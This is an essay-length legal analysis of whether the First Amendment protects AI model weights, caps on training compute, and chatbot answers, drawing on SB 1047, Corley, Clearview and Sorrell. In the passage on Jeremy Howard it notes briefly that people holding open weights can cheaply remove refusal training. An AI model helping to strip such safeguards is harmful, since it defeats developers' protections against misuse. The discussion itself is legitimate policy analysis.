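The critics' second argument was that a model's answers are speech, so California could not forbid a model that gives instructions for making a bioweapon. The three professors replied that developers design these systems to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither the developer nor the user knows or believes. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing about. The professors would treat a general AI model as a tool for expression, which gets some protection but less than speech itself. In their view, a law that forbade AI models from producing criticism of the government would still be unconstitutional, and so would a version of SB 1047 under which officials rejected every certificate without reading it.

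They also had a fallback argument in case a court found weights or answers partly expressive. When something is both expressive and functional, courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules about its function, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program in *Corley*. The Supreme Court also allows restrictions on some especially dangerous speech, including speech integral to a crime and speech that materially assists foreign terrorists.

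This fallback argument is stronger where it relies on *Corley*. When the Supreme Court upheld the ban on expert advice to terrorist groups in 2010, it stressed that the law applied to people working with or for those groups and left everyone free to speak independently. A company that posts its weights publicly isn't working with anyone in particular, and it wouldn't normally intend to further a specific crime.

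It is also hard to say that SB 1047 regulated weights only for what they do. The bill covered models that could carry out serious cyberattacks as well as those that could help make weapons. A model that breaks into a power station's computers does damage even if nobody reads its output, but someone has to read and understand a model's explanation of how to make a nerve agent before it can cause harm. Under *O'Brien*, a developer could therefore argue that a rule against the second kind of model is aimed at information. California could answer that it was restricting a machine that produces weapon designs on demand, whatever words it uses. That answer is easier to accept if the model's explanations are not themselves speech.

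Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so no court had to settle the matter. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His veto message did not rely on the First Amendment.

### The case for coverage

Lawyers who favour coverage have argued both that weights are like object code and that they are like a collection of other people's writing.

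Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment*, make the first argument on behalf of the Abundance Institute. They say that weights communicate information to a computer, as object code does, and they quote a judge who said that a player piano's roll is speech even though it is "wholly functional". They add that many others besides the developer have an interest in open weights, including the websites that host them, programmers who build on them and users who create things with the results. They also argue that a rule requiring developers to train a model to give answers the government prefers should face strict scrutiny.

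The last point is persuasive, but the piano roll quotation is weak authority. It comes from a trial judge's 1996 decision in *Bernstein*, and the appeal left the status of object code open. *Corley* would help Chilson and Whitehair more, because its presumption in favour of code that programmers share extends to object code. But they would have to show that programmers can also extract information from weights, and their best evidence for that is interpretability research.

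Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, makes the more ambitious argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), though he limits it to language models. He treats an AI system's algorithms as instructions, and courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny to laws restricting instructions. He treats the weights as data, which in a language model represent a huge body of "pure speech". He therefore argues for strict scrutiny of laws aimed at the weights and intermediate scrutiny of laws aimed at the algorithms. Mark and Scher take nearly the opposite view.

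Paradis relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court said presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive, even when a social media company does it with algorithms. He argues that choosing the text for a language model also involves editorial judgment. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Chinese developers remove politically sensitive material from their training data, and the Chinese Communist Party has released a chatbot to represent "Xi Jinping Thought".

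He also has a good reply to the claim that weights can't be speech because nobody can read them. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in an optical fibre either, yet both carry speech. *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a wiretapping case that Krause discusses in her opinion on gun files, supports him. Someone had secretly recorded a phone call between union officials, and the Supreme Court treated handing over the recording as speech. The tape was useless without a player, but the purpose of delivering it was to give the recipient the words.

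*Bartnicki* also gives a reason to distinguish weights from recordings. Language models transform their data far more than ordinary recordings do, and that matters legally because the Court cared about the purpose of the delivery. A person plays a tape or a CD to hear what somebody put on it, whereas someone downloads Juniper to get new answers to her own questions, not to recover the chemistry textbooks it trained on. Paradis concedes that models transform their data more, but he doesn't see why that should matter legally.

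In copyright cases, courts outside the United States have disagreed about whether weights contain the works used in training. In November 2025 a High Court judge in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of some song lyrics, because simple prompts could retrieve them. If the Munich court was right, some weights contain speech. But memorised passages are mostly an accident of training, and a developer would struggle to argue that it was publishing a model to share them.

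Paradis's argument about editorial judgment would succeed against a law requiring developers to remove criticism of the police from their training data, because that law would interfere with exactly the judgment he describes. The argument fails against SB 1047, which would have applied whatever point of view the training text expressed. Similarly, an editor's choice of poems for an anthology is speech, but a ban on printing the book in poisonous ink would not restrict that choice.

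Even if Paradis is right, the government could regulate language models. He notes that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny, and he thinks legislators could ban AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs.

### One set of weights, released in three ways

A court could use the Third Circuit's factors for deciding when code is speech to help it choose between these arguments. No court has applied them to weights, so what follows is partly guesswork.

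Suppose New Jersey made it a crime to distribute the weights of any model that can help people make nerve agents, and Juniper's makers challenged the law there. They might want to distribute the same file in three ways:

- They publish it for researchers, with a paper on how they trained the model and a map of which parts of the network seem to represent which chemical concepts.
- They put it in an app that anyone can download and run, with no documentation beyond the installation instructions.
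- They send it privately to a paint manufacturer, which will run it on its own servers.

| Factor | Research release | Download for running | Private transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers for a machine, with text explaining them | The same numbers, packaged to run | The same numbers |
| Use in context | Researchers examine the weights and test the paper's claims, though some people just run the model | Users type questions and never open the file | The manufacturer's servers run the model |
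| Who communicates with whom | Researchers with other researchers | The company with users' computers | The company with its customer's computers |
| Purpose | Sharing and checking findings, as well as running the model | Running the model | Running the model |
| What the file communicates | How Juniper represents chemistry, to people with the right tools | Nothing directly, though users learn from the answers | Nothing directly, though employees learn from the answers |

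The first factor hardly distinguishes the releases, because the file is the same each time. The other four favour coverage for the research release and weigh against it for the private transfer. Trevino and Nikolich's test would give the same result for all three because it depends on what weights are mostly for, whereas the Third Circuit considers the particular use that a law burdens.

New Jersey could fairly reply that although the paper in the research release is obviously speech, the statute doesn't restrict it, so the company must show that the weights themselves communicate something. The company could say that other researchers need the weights to check the map of chemical concepts, much as Bernstein's colleagues needed his source code to check his work. The state could raise the serious objection that biologists sometimes need a sample of a virus to check a published result, and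 mailing a virus to a colleague isn't speech. The company's best response is that a virus is a physical organism, whereas researchers who study the weights are studying information and may publish their findings in terms of the weights themselves. A judge could reasonably decide either way, but this release has the best chance of the three.

Under the factors alone, the download resembles the trading program in *Vartuli*, but that program only gave trading signals, while Juniper answers whatever people ask. Users could therefore bring the claim that Rozenshtein allows, that the law cuts them off from a tool they use to learn and write. That claim belongs to the users and concerns Juniper's answers, so it could succeed even if the weights are not speech. It would be weaker if New Jersey let them use Juniper through the company's website.

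The paint manufacturer's transfer would probably fall outside the First Amendment, but not because it is private. If the company privately sent the same file to an outside auditor to examine and report on the weights, the factors would look much more like those for the research release.

If the company persuaded the court that the First Amendment covers the weights, New Jersey would have to justify its law, probably under intermediate scrutiny if the court followed *Corley*. Preventing nerve gas attacks is about as substantial an interest as a state can have, so the company would do better to argue that the law burdens substantially more speech than necessary. Researchers could say that the state should have exempted releases to people it had vetted. The state could answer that anyone can run a publicly posted file, whatever the publisher's purpose.

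### "Politicians can't change math"

In *Politicians can't change math* (2024), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of Answer.AI, attacked SB 1047 without mentioning free speech. He argued that no developer can promise that a released model won't cause harm, because anyone who downloads it can change its weights, and changing less than 0.1% of them can completely change how the model behaves. He concluded that a law holding developers responsible for modified versions would stop them from releasing weights at all. He compared such a law to making a microwave manufacturer swear that its ovens will be harmless even after customers have rebuilt a quarter of the parts.

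The quarter refers to a duty that Howard says was in the bill, which applied even if others changed up to 25% of the weights. The figure seems to come from a draft provision about the amount of computing used to retrain a model, not the share of weights changed. His main point doesn't depend on the figure. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can usually remove that training at little expense.

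Retraining a model for misuse isn't always easy. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model trained without text about biological threats was much harder to retrain on that subject, and resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a determined group could presumably train it for longer. So developers can make misuse harder, but Howard is still right that they can't guarantee to prevent it.

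This is an objection to a particular legal duty. It would apply equally to microwaves, which nobody considers speech, and it would disappear if the legislature changed the duty. Howard himself suggests making developers responsible for their models only until someone else modifies them, or regulating how people use AI. The legislature could also require reasonable care, as the law does of carmakers, who can't guarantee that nobody will tamper with the brakes. California's legislators moved SB 1047 toward that standard before sending it to the governor.

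Howard's argument could still help a developer in a free-speech case, but only if the developer first showed that the First Amendment covers its weights. A court would then ask whether the law burdens much more speech than necessary. A law that demanded a guarantee no one can give would amount to a ban on open release, and the state would have to defend it as one. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein likewise say that a safety standard officials deliberately made impossible to meet would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

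## Can a government limit the computing used to train AI?

An American government could probably limit the size of training runs if the limit applied regardless of a model's purpose and there was good evidence that large runs are dangerous. No court has ruled on such a limit. The main objection is that companies train language models to produce words, so limiting training indirectly limits what people can write and read with them. This objection doesn't depend on whether model weights are speech.

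### The size of a training run

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's individual weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

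Suppose the company in Ohio wants to train a successor to Juniper with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ operations. A single chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years, so finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, they need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as the data centre whose backup generators a Montana planner compared with the needs of every household in Missoula.

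A person working by hand, at one operation a second, would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. If everyone alive shared the work, it would still take about 400 million years. So a ban on runs of this size is very different from a ban on pencil and paper. The engineer could still do all the mathematics she is able to do, and her laptop would need tens of thousands of years to reach the limit. Even the original Juniper would be legal, because 5,000 chips running for three months at the same speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

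A training run on this scale looks much more like an industrial process than a thought. The scale also makes a limit easier to enforce, because 29,000 chips are hard to hide. But it doesn't put training outside the First Amendment, since printing a newspaper also takes heavy machinery, electricity and a lot of money.

### Three imagined laws

Suppose Congress considers three laws about models like Juniper's successor.

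| Imagined law | What it restricts | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations | Conduct, whatever the model is for | The *O'Brien* test at most |
| Nobody may publish a method for training a model that large | Publication on one subject | Strict scrutiny, or the test for prior restraints if officials stop publication in advance |
| Nobody may train a model on texts that criticise the government | Training, according to the viewpoint of the text | Strict scrutiny |

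The ban on critical texts would almost certainly fail, even if a court decided that training is not speech, because of *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court case about Vermont's prescription records that the publishers of gun files had cited. Drug companies used the records to learn what each doctor prescribed and improve their sales pitches. Vermont let researchers, insurers and journalists use the records but banned their use in marketing without the doctor's consent. The state argued that selling and using data is conduct, and an appeals court had said that similar records deserved no more protection than beef jerky. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. It said that even if the records were a mere commodity, Vermont had kept them from speakers whose message it disliked, much as if it had forbidden trade magazines to buy ink.

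Congress therefore could not help its case by arguing that training on critical texts is only computation. The Court made a similar point in 1992, when it said that a city may ban obscene works but may not ban only those that criticise the city government.

The ban on publishing the method restricts speech about a particular subject, and it would apply to universities as well as companies. Mark and Scher point out that training techniques are close or identical to those taught in graduate courses. The government would also have trouble showing that it needed the ban. A reader who learns the method still can't use it without 29,000 chips, so limiting training runs would address much of the danger without stopping anyone from publishing.

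A cap on the computing used to train AI sets no rules about what the model learns or what anyone publishes, so the dispute is over whether the First Amendment applies to it at all.

### The case that a cap burdens speech

A 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, considers a hypothetical ban on training or using AI models beyond a certain size. It distinguishes whether code is expressive from whether the purpose of running it is expressive, two questions that people often merge. Software that steers a driverless car may express something to the engineers who read it, but the computation that turns the wheel doesn't. Generative AI is different because people use it to make prose, pictures, music and video. On this argument, the production of expression is one of the main things the ban would restrict, so the burden on speech would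 be hard to call incidental.

The article's example is *Unsupervised*, a 24-foot-square AI artwork by Refik Anadol at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. It shows computing used for expression, but it's a poor example of what a cap would prevent, because Anadol's studio trained its model on the museum's own collection, which takes far less computing than training a large language model.

Volokh and Bambauer (2020) made a more developed version of the argument in *Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law*, which defended the facial recognition company Clearview AI. They argued that the First Amendment protects the "upstream" activities that make speech possible, such as gathering and analysing information. They cited a 2012 appeals court decision that people may record the police in public without the officers' consent. Banning a recording suppresses it as effectively as banning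 its distribution. They also cited a case about tattoo parlours, in which another appeals court refused to separate the process of making pure speech from the product. By the same reasoning, if Congress stopped the training run for Juniper's successor, it would also prevent that model from answering questions.

*Sorrell* helps here too, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in it that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". It is uncertain how far that sentence extends, because Vermont had asked for an exception for the records in that case and the justices saw no need to decide whether to grant one. The sentence also fits a camera better than a training run, because a camera produces the recording that people want to watch. A training run produces 500 billion numbers, and users get information only when they later question the finished model.

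A training run is more like building a printing press, which is one reason a developer's best precedent may be a tax case. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the ink and paper that publications used. Minnesota had exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974, only 11 publishers, which produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, had to pay the tax, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total.

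The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on ink and paper because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few large papers. Ink and paper aren't speech, and the Court did not accuse Minnesota of trying to punish anyone, but a government with that power could use it as a threat. Louisiana had done roughly that in the 1930s, with what a circular from Senator Huey Long and the governor called "a tax on lying". It applied to the advertising revenue of newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000, nearly all of which opposed Long.

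For an AI company, chips and electricity are like ink and paper, and the computing cap is like the $100,000 exemption. Only a few companies could afford enough computing to exceed it. If officials could raise or lower the cap at will, those companies might hesitate to release a model that embarrassed the government.

But Minnesota's tax differed from a cap on training. The Court said that governments may apply general economic rules to newspapers, but Minnesota had written a special rule for publications. A cap on all training would also apply to models that forecast the weather or design proteins. Minnesota's only explanation for taxing the biggest papers was fairness, although it gave small businesses outside the press no similar exemption. Congress would have a better reason to single out the largest training runs, because they may be more dangerous, which nobody thought was true of newspapers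 that used more than $100,000 of ink. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) say in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that training computation correlates strongly with advanced capabilities, and that the models trained with the most computation are the most likely to develop new abilities that pose unusual risks.

Congress could lose this advantage by drafting the cap badly. A limit on training "models that generate text" would resemble the ink tax much more than a limit on all training would. Even a general limit might mostly affect companies whose models generate text, and a developer would surely offer evidence of that.

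The government has also limited a physical material used for speech, for everyone who used it. During the Second World War, the United States rationed newsprint, and many newspapers printed fewer pages. The rationing seems never to have led to a Supreme Court ruling, so it is better evidence of what Americans have tolerated in an emergency than of what the law allows.

In June 2026 Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, called for test cases. Bringing one against a cap on computing would be difficult, because federal courts decide only actual disputes and no American law yet forbids a training run for being too large. A developer would need to show that the law prevented a run it had planned.

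### The bookshop and the ink

The government's best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books*, from 1986. Undercover investigators had found prostitution at an adult bookshop near Buffalo, and New York law let a court close the building for a year. New York's highest court applied the *O'Brien* test and sided with the shop. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that *O'Brien* has "no relevance" to a law that penalises non-expressive activity. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that, unlike the symbolic draft-card burning in *O'Brien*, the sexual activity in the shop had "absolutely no element of protected expression" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.*). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the case would be different if a city used such a law as a pretext for closing a shop because of its books.

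If a court treated a training run like the prostitution in the bookshop, the cap would need only a rational basis, and the company would lose quickly. The comparison is imperfect because the prostitution had nothing to do with selling books, while training is how a company makes the thing that produces the words. A closer match would be a city that shuts a printing works because its solvents are leaking into a river, a harm that doesn't depend on what the works prints. If the city instead closed the works for printing too many pages, it would have a First Amendment problem.

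A cap on training falls somewhere between these cases. Its purpose is to prevent harm from what large models can do, which may include writing. In *Arcara*, the Court said that the First Amendment still applies if expressive conduct drew the penalty, as with O'Brien's draft card, or if a law about non-expressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as with the ink tax. The company couldn't easily make the first argument, because a run of 10²⁶ operations breaks the law whether or not anyone means to express anything by it. It would have to argue that the cap inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as the ink tax did.

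In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless the video app's Chinese owner sold it. The justices said in *TikTok v. Garland* that they had never set out a clear framework for deciding when a rule about non-expressive activity burdens speakers so disproportionately that it needs closer review. They left that question open by assuming that the First Amendment applied, and they found that the law satisfied it. A judge who thought a cap on training compute would pass the *O'Brien* test might well make the same assumption and uphold the cap.

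### Computing faceprints

The Clearview litigation is a closer comparison to AI training than a bookshop is, because it concerns large-scale computation on material from the internet. Clearview collected more than three billion photographs, used AI to measure the geometry of each face, and let police search these "faceprints". Illinois requires companies to get a person's consent before capturing a faceprint. Clearview argued that this law restricted its speech because the company was analysing public information. Three trial judges rejected its First Amendment defence, each in a different way.

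In August 2021, Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson of a state court in Chicago accepted that making faceprints "involves expression and its predicates" and deserves some protection. She applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the consent rule was no broader than necessary. According to Law Street Media, she treated the law as content-neutral because its exceptions for particular speakers didn't appear to favour any viewpoint. EFF, the digital rights group whose lawyers had helped Bernstein challenge the encryption rules, approved of her reasoning. The group supports a right to code and also supports requiring consent before someone's face is captured.

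In February 2022, federal judge Sharon Johnson Coleman found that Clearview's process had both speech and non-speech elements. She distinguished the public photographs from the "additional conduct" of extracting biometric data from them (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Valentine's Day Order Gives No Love to Clearview AI's First Amendment Arguments*, 2022). She then applied the *O'Brien* test and found its conditions met.

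Judge Evelio Grillo of the Alameda County Superior Court in California went further in a suit under that state's privacy law. His *Order re* (2022) divides Clearview's business into four steps: collecting photographs, analysing the faces, keeping the database and selling the information to police. He saw nothing unlawful in collecting the photographs or selling products to police. But he held that the analysis and the database were "not 'speech'", and that if they were unlawful, the lawful steps before and after could not make them lawful.

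A court could divide the making of an AI model in the same way. Writing the source code and publishing a paper about the results would be speech, and the computation in between would not. Vera Eidelman, a lawyer at the ACLU, which brought the Chicago case, argued for treating an intermediate step separately. She wrote that the First Amendment does not protect a burglar while he is stealing documents, even if he plans to publish them. Tech Policy Press' *The First Amendment Should Protect Us from Facial Recognition Technologies* warned that Clearview's theory could shield any company that scrapes data without consent and turns it into AI outputs.

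Still, a burglar wrongs someone during the burglary, and in the judges' view Clearview invaded a person's privacy by computing the faceprint. Training a model on properly licensed text wrongs nobody at the time. Any harm would come later, from what someone does with the model or what the model does as an agent. The Clearview rulings therefore support the claim that computation can be conduct, but a government would need a separate justification for limiting conduct that is harmless in itself.

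These rulings don't carry much authority either, since the judges were all deciding early motions, before any trial. A California appeals court upheld Grillo's decision in May 2025, but Bloomberg Law (2025) reported that the opinion was unpublished and concerned a state law against lawsuits that target speech on public issues. The appeals judges stressed that Clearview sold a commercial service and delivered its results in confidence, which wouldn't be true of a chatbot open to the public. The federal case had ended that March in a settlement that gave the plaintiffs a 23% stake in Clearview.

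The Illinois rulings also have critics. The Federalist Society's *ACLU v. Clearview AI* argues that Meyerson's decision is in tension with a 2020 Supreme Court case about robocalls. Congress had banned such calls but allowed them for collecting government debts, and the justices treated that exception as content-based. This is a reason to be careful when drafting exemptions to a cap on training. An exemption for medical research might be sensible, but a developer could use it to argue that the cap depends on what the model is about.

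### The cap under the O'Brien test

If a court did apply *O'Brien*, the government would have to satisfy each of its four conditions.

Congress may regulate commerce between the states, and courts have read that power broadly. *LLMs and SCOTUS* cites a 1942 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew, even though he fed it to animals on his own farm. A limit on a company that buys 29,000 chips and sells its model across the country would be far easier to justify. A state could rely on its general power to protect health and safety, but its cap would do little if the company could train in another state.

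Preventing large cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons is plainly a substantial government interest. The most serious difficulty is probably showing, with evidence, that a cap on training compute furthers that interest.

**No connection with suppressing expression.** A cap that treats models of language, weather and proteins alike looks neutral, but a neutral-looking law can still fail if its purpose is to suppress expression. In *Sorrell*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a government that demands two years' notice for every parade permit because it wants to frustrate an approaching demonstration.

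Congress could create the same problem by including findings in the law creating the cap that large models mislead voters or spread bad ideas. A sponsor's careless speech wouldn't matter much, but findings the legislature formally adopts would. Vermont's legislature found that drug companies' messages often conflicted with the state's goals, and the justices used that finding as evidence against the state. The safest findings for a cap would concern what large models can do through software and machines, such as breaking into a power station. The more the government relied on the dangers of what models explain to people, the more easily a developer could argue, as critics of SB 1047 might have, that the real target was information.

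The company would argue that a limit on training compute burdens speech more than necessary, because Congress could require tests before release, better security, or restrictions on particular uses without limiting training. The government could reply that some dangers come before release, because someone might steal the weights or the company might lose control of a model it was using internally. That reply might be enough, because intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive rule.

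The company might also argue that its own model would only write poems. That argument rarely works against a content-neutral rule. Courts consider the overall problem the rule addresses, which is why a quiet band can't ignore a city's controls on amplifiers.

The level of the cap matters more. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, people could still use every existing model and train many new ones. In 1994 the Supreme Court struck down a town's ban on most signs at people's homes because it almost closed off a whole medium, even though the Court accepted for the sake of argument that the ban was neutral. A cap on training at 10²⁶ operations is more like a limit on the size of signs. If Congress set the cap so low that nobody could train a useful language model, the comparison with the sign ban would become persuasive.

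### Duties and prohibitions

Governments already use amounts of computation, called compute thresholds, to decide which AI developers have extra duties. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A company that crosses one of these thresholds may have to report, test or publish something, but it can continue training.

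Any compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Weil and colleagues reply that a speed limit of 65 miles an hour rather than 66 is arbitrary too. They recommend using computation as an initial filter, followed by tests of a model's capabilities, because computation is easier to measure but capabilities are a better guide to risk. The same threshold is harder to defend as a cap, because a cap would prohibit a harmless weather model that exceeded it, while a filter would only give its developer some unnecessary paperwork.

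Campaigners and researchers have both proposed prohibiting large training runs. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A voluntary pause raises no First Amendment issue, but the signatories also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly, as Scientific American noted. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a moratorium at that level would have been stricter than the imagined cap.

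In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would target the feared danger more directly than a limit on computing operations does. It would also be harder to obey, because a company may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. Criminal laws must give people fair notice of what they forbid, so Congress would probably have to define superintelligence by test results or return to a limit on computing. The choice of tests would matter under the First Amendment. A ban on models that can take over computer networks concerns what a machine does, but a ban on models that write more persuasively than any human would look like a restriction on persuasion.

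The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one-hundredth of the imagined cap. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. The two parts depend on each other in practice, since a better method lets a developer do more with the same chips. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. In American law, though, the limit on training runs would face at most the *O'Brien* test, while a rule against publishing research would face the much stricter tests for censorship. A treaty wouldn't change that, because treaties can't override the First Amendment.

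### Evidence of danger and effectiveness

A case about cable television suggests how a court might examine the evidence for a cap. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local television stations because it feared many would otherwise fail. The Supreme Court decided in 1994 that intermediate scrutiny applied but that the government hadn't yet shown the danger was real. A lower court then gathered evidence for 18 months. In 1997 the justices upheld the law five to four, saying that judges should give weight to Congress's predictions when substantial evidence supports them.

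In the TikTok case, the justices accepted a prediction supported by less evidence. The government feared that China would use the app to collect data on Americans, and the justices didn't require proof that China had already done so. A government defending a cap on computing could therefore rely on forecasts instead of waiting for a catastrophe. It also wouldn't have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm, as it would to stop the engineer from publishing her method.

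The government would still need stronger evidence than general alarm. The most useful evidence would compare models above and below the limit. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would look reasonable if tests showed that models trained with more could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, that models trained with less couldn't, and that developers' safeguards often failed. By outside estimates, leading developers already sell models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Congress would therefore have to show that those models are causing serious harm, or choose a higher limit and explain why the danger begins there.

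The evidence that a cap would work is mixed. Weil and colleagues consider training computation difficult to game, and say that companies can usually tell whether they are above or below a threshold. But they also say a threshold can become obsolete when engineers find more efficient methods, train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation), or have a model do more computation each time it answers, which doesn't count as training.

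Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. At the end of 2026, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would block a model that took 10²⁷. By the spring of 2030, an equally capable model would take only about 10²⁶, and the cap would no longer block it. Developers abroad might build one sooner. The government could answer that a three-year delay is worthwhile, particularly if companies and regulators use the time to improve safeguards. That argument would be respectable under intermediate scrutiny, which doesn't require a rule to solve the whole problem.

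The argument for a cap on training compute would be weaker if the cap had no expiry date. Weil and colleagues criticise the final version of SB 1047 because its thresholds could be updated only for inflation. If Congress made the same mistake, a judge who upheld the cap in 2027 might have good reason to strike it down a few years later. By then, companies might be able to build the models Congress feared with smaller training runs, and the cap might mainly stop people from training large but harmless ones.

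## Are a model's answers and values protected speech?

A legislature could regulate what a model tells people, or the values its developer trains it to follow, instead of limiting the model's size. The First Amendment probably covers most of a chatbot's answers, if only because people have a right to read them. But no appeals court appears to have ruled on this, and lawyers disagree about how much protection that coverage would give.

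### Three people who might hold the right

Suppose a student in Columbus asks Juniper to write an opinion article against a tax on fertiliser. She corrects two sentences and posts the article under her own name, and a neighbour reads it. If Ohio made it illegal for AI systems to criticise taxes, Juniper's developer could object that the law interferes with its choices about how its model behaves. The student could object that she can no longer use the model to express her opinion, and the neighbour could object that the state is keeping an argument from him. Often the user and the reader are the same person, because most people who ask a chatbot a question just want to read the answer.

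None of them has to claim that Juniper itself has rights. Homer has no constitutional rights either, but a ban on the *Iliad* would violate the rights of publishers and readers. In 2023 the legal writer Benjamin Wittes called language models "the first machines with First Amendment rights", though he warned against taking this literally. As Salib explains in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), American law gives speech rights only to US citizens and to people in the United States. Companies have these rights only because of the people who make them up.

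The lack of a human author makes some rules hard to apply. A politician who sues for libel must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If Juniper falsely claims that the politician took a bribe, nobody at the company will have known about the sentence. Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, examines such rules in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026). But this problem concerns who should pay for a false statement, and it doesn't affect whether the neighbour may read the article on the fertiliser tax.

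### The case for protection

Eugene Volokh, who also helped defend Clearview, wrote *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson. They thought a developer's own rights could protect some output, but they put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the policy group TechFreedom, also begins with the reader. He argues that a text's effect on the person reading it is what matters, whatever its origin. One of his precedents is a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court protected householders' right to receive a Jehovah's Witness's leaflets. His most useful precedent is a 1965 case about a Chinese propaganda magazine. The Court struck down a law that made Corliss Lamont return a card saying he wanted the magazine, even though the law didn't ban it. The decision rested on Lamont's rights as a reader, so it didn't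 matter whether the publisher in China had any rights.

A government might answer that people have a right only to whatever information developers may lawfully produce. Barthold replies with *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Supreme Court objected that a frightened bookseller would sell only what he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books. By the same reasoning, a developer liable for every bad answer would train its model to refuse many harmless questions. This is a good argument against liability without fault, but a weaker one against other rules, because *Smith* left states free to punish a seller who knew what he was selling.

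Barthold's other argument, about editorial control, comes from *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case that Michel Paradis used to argue that weights are speech. Florida and Texas had tried to limit how large social media companies remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. Barthold thinks a developer makes the same kind of choice when it selects training data, decides how a model should behave and builds in guardrails.

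*Moody* leaves room for doubt about this. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to what users do. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice at all if it hands the decisions to an AI. Barthold thinks requiring a human choice behind each output is unworkable, and he has a point, because no judge could examine a billion answers one by one. Still, when Juniper says which solvent will clean a flask, the company has no editorial policy beyond wanting the answer to be right. The argument for protection is much stronger where a developer has a policy, such as that its model shouldn't take sides on abortion.

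Barthold also describes what could happen if output were not speech, comparing it to Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which a Soviet library gradually replaces its histories with new versions. Barthold writes that a government that controlled language models could do the same faster and without anyone noticing. Ohio, for example, could order Juniper to praise the governor. Anyone who denies that output is speech needs another reason why Ohio can't do this.

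### The case against

Salib begins by arguing that when a model produces an answer, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. One of his reasons, which he and two colleagues also gave in defending SB 1047, is that models produce many statements their developers don't know or believe. As an example, he suggests asking a model for its favourite number. He argues that users aren't speaking either, because they want something they hadn't already thought of. He compares the developer to a parent, who doesn't speak her child's words, and the user to someone in a conversation, who doesn't speak the other person's words.

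Developers have more control over a model than the comparison with parents suggests. During training, they reward some kinds of answer and discourage others many thousands of times. They also write system prompts, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. If Juniper's makers instruct it to say that animal testing is wrong, the answer is the company's opinion even though nobody there chose the words.

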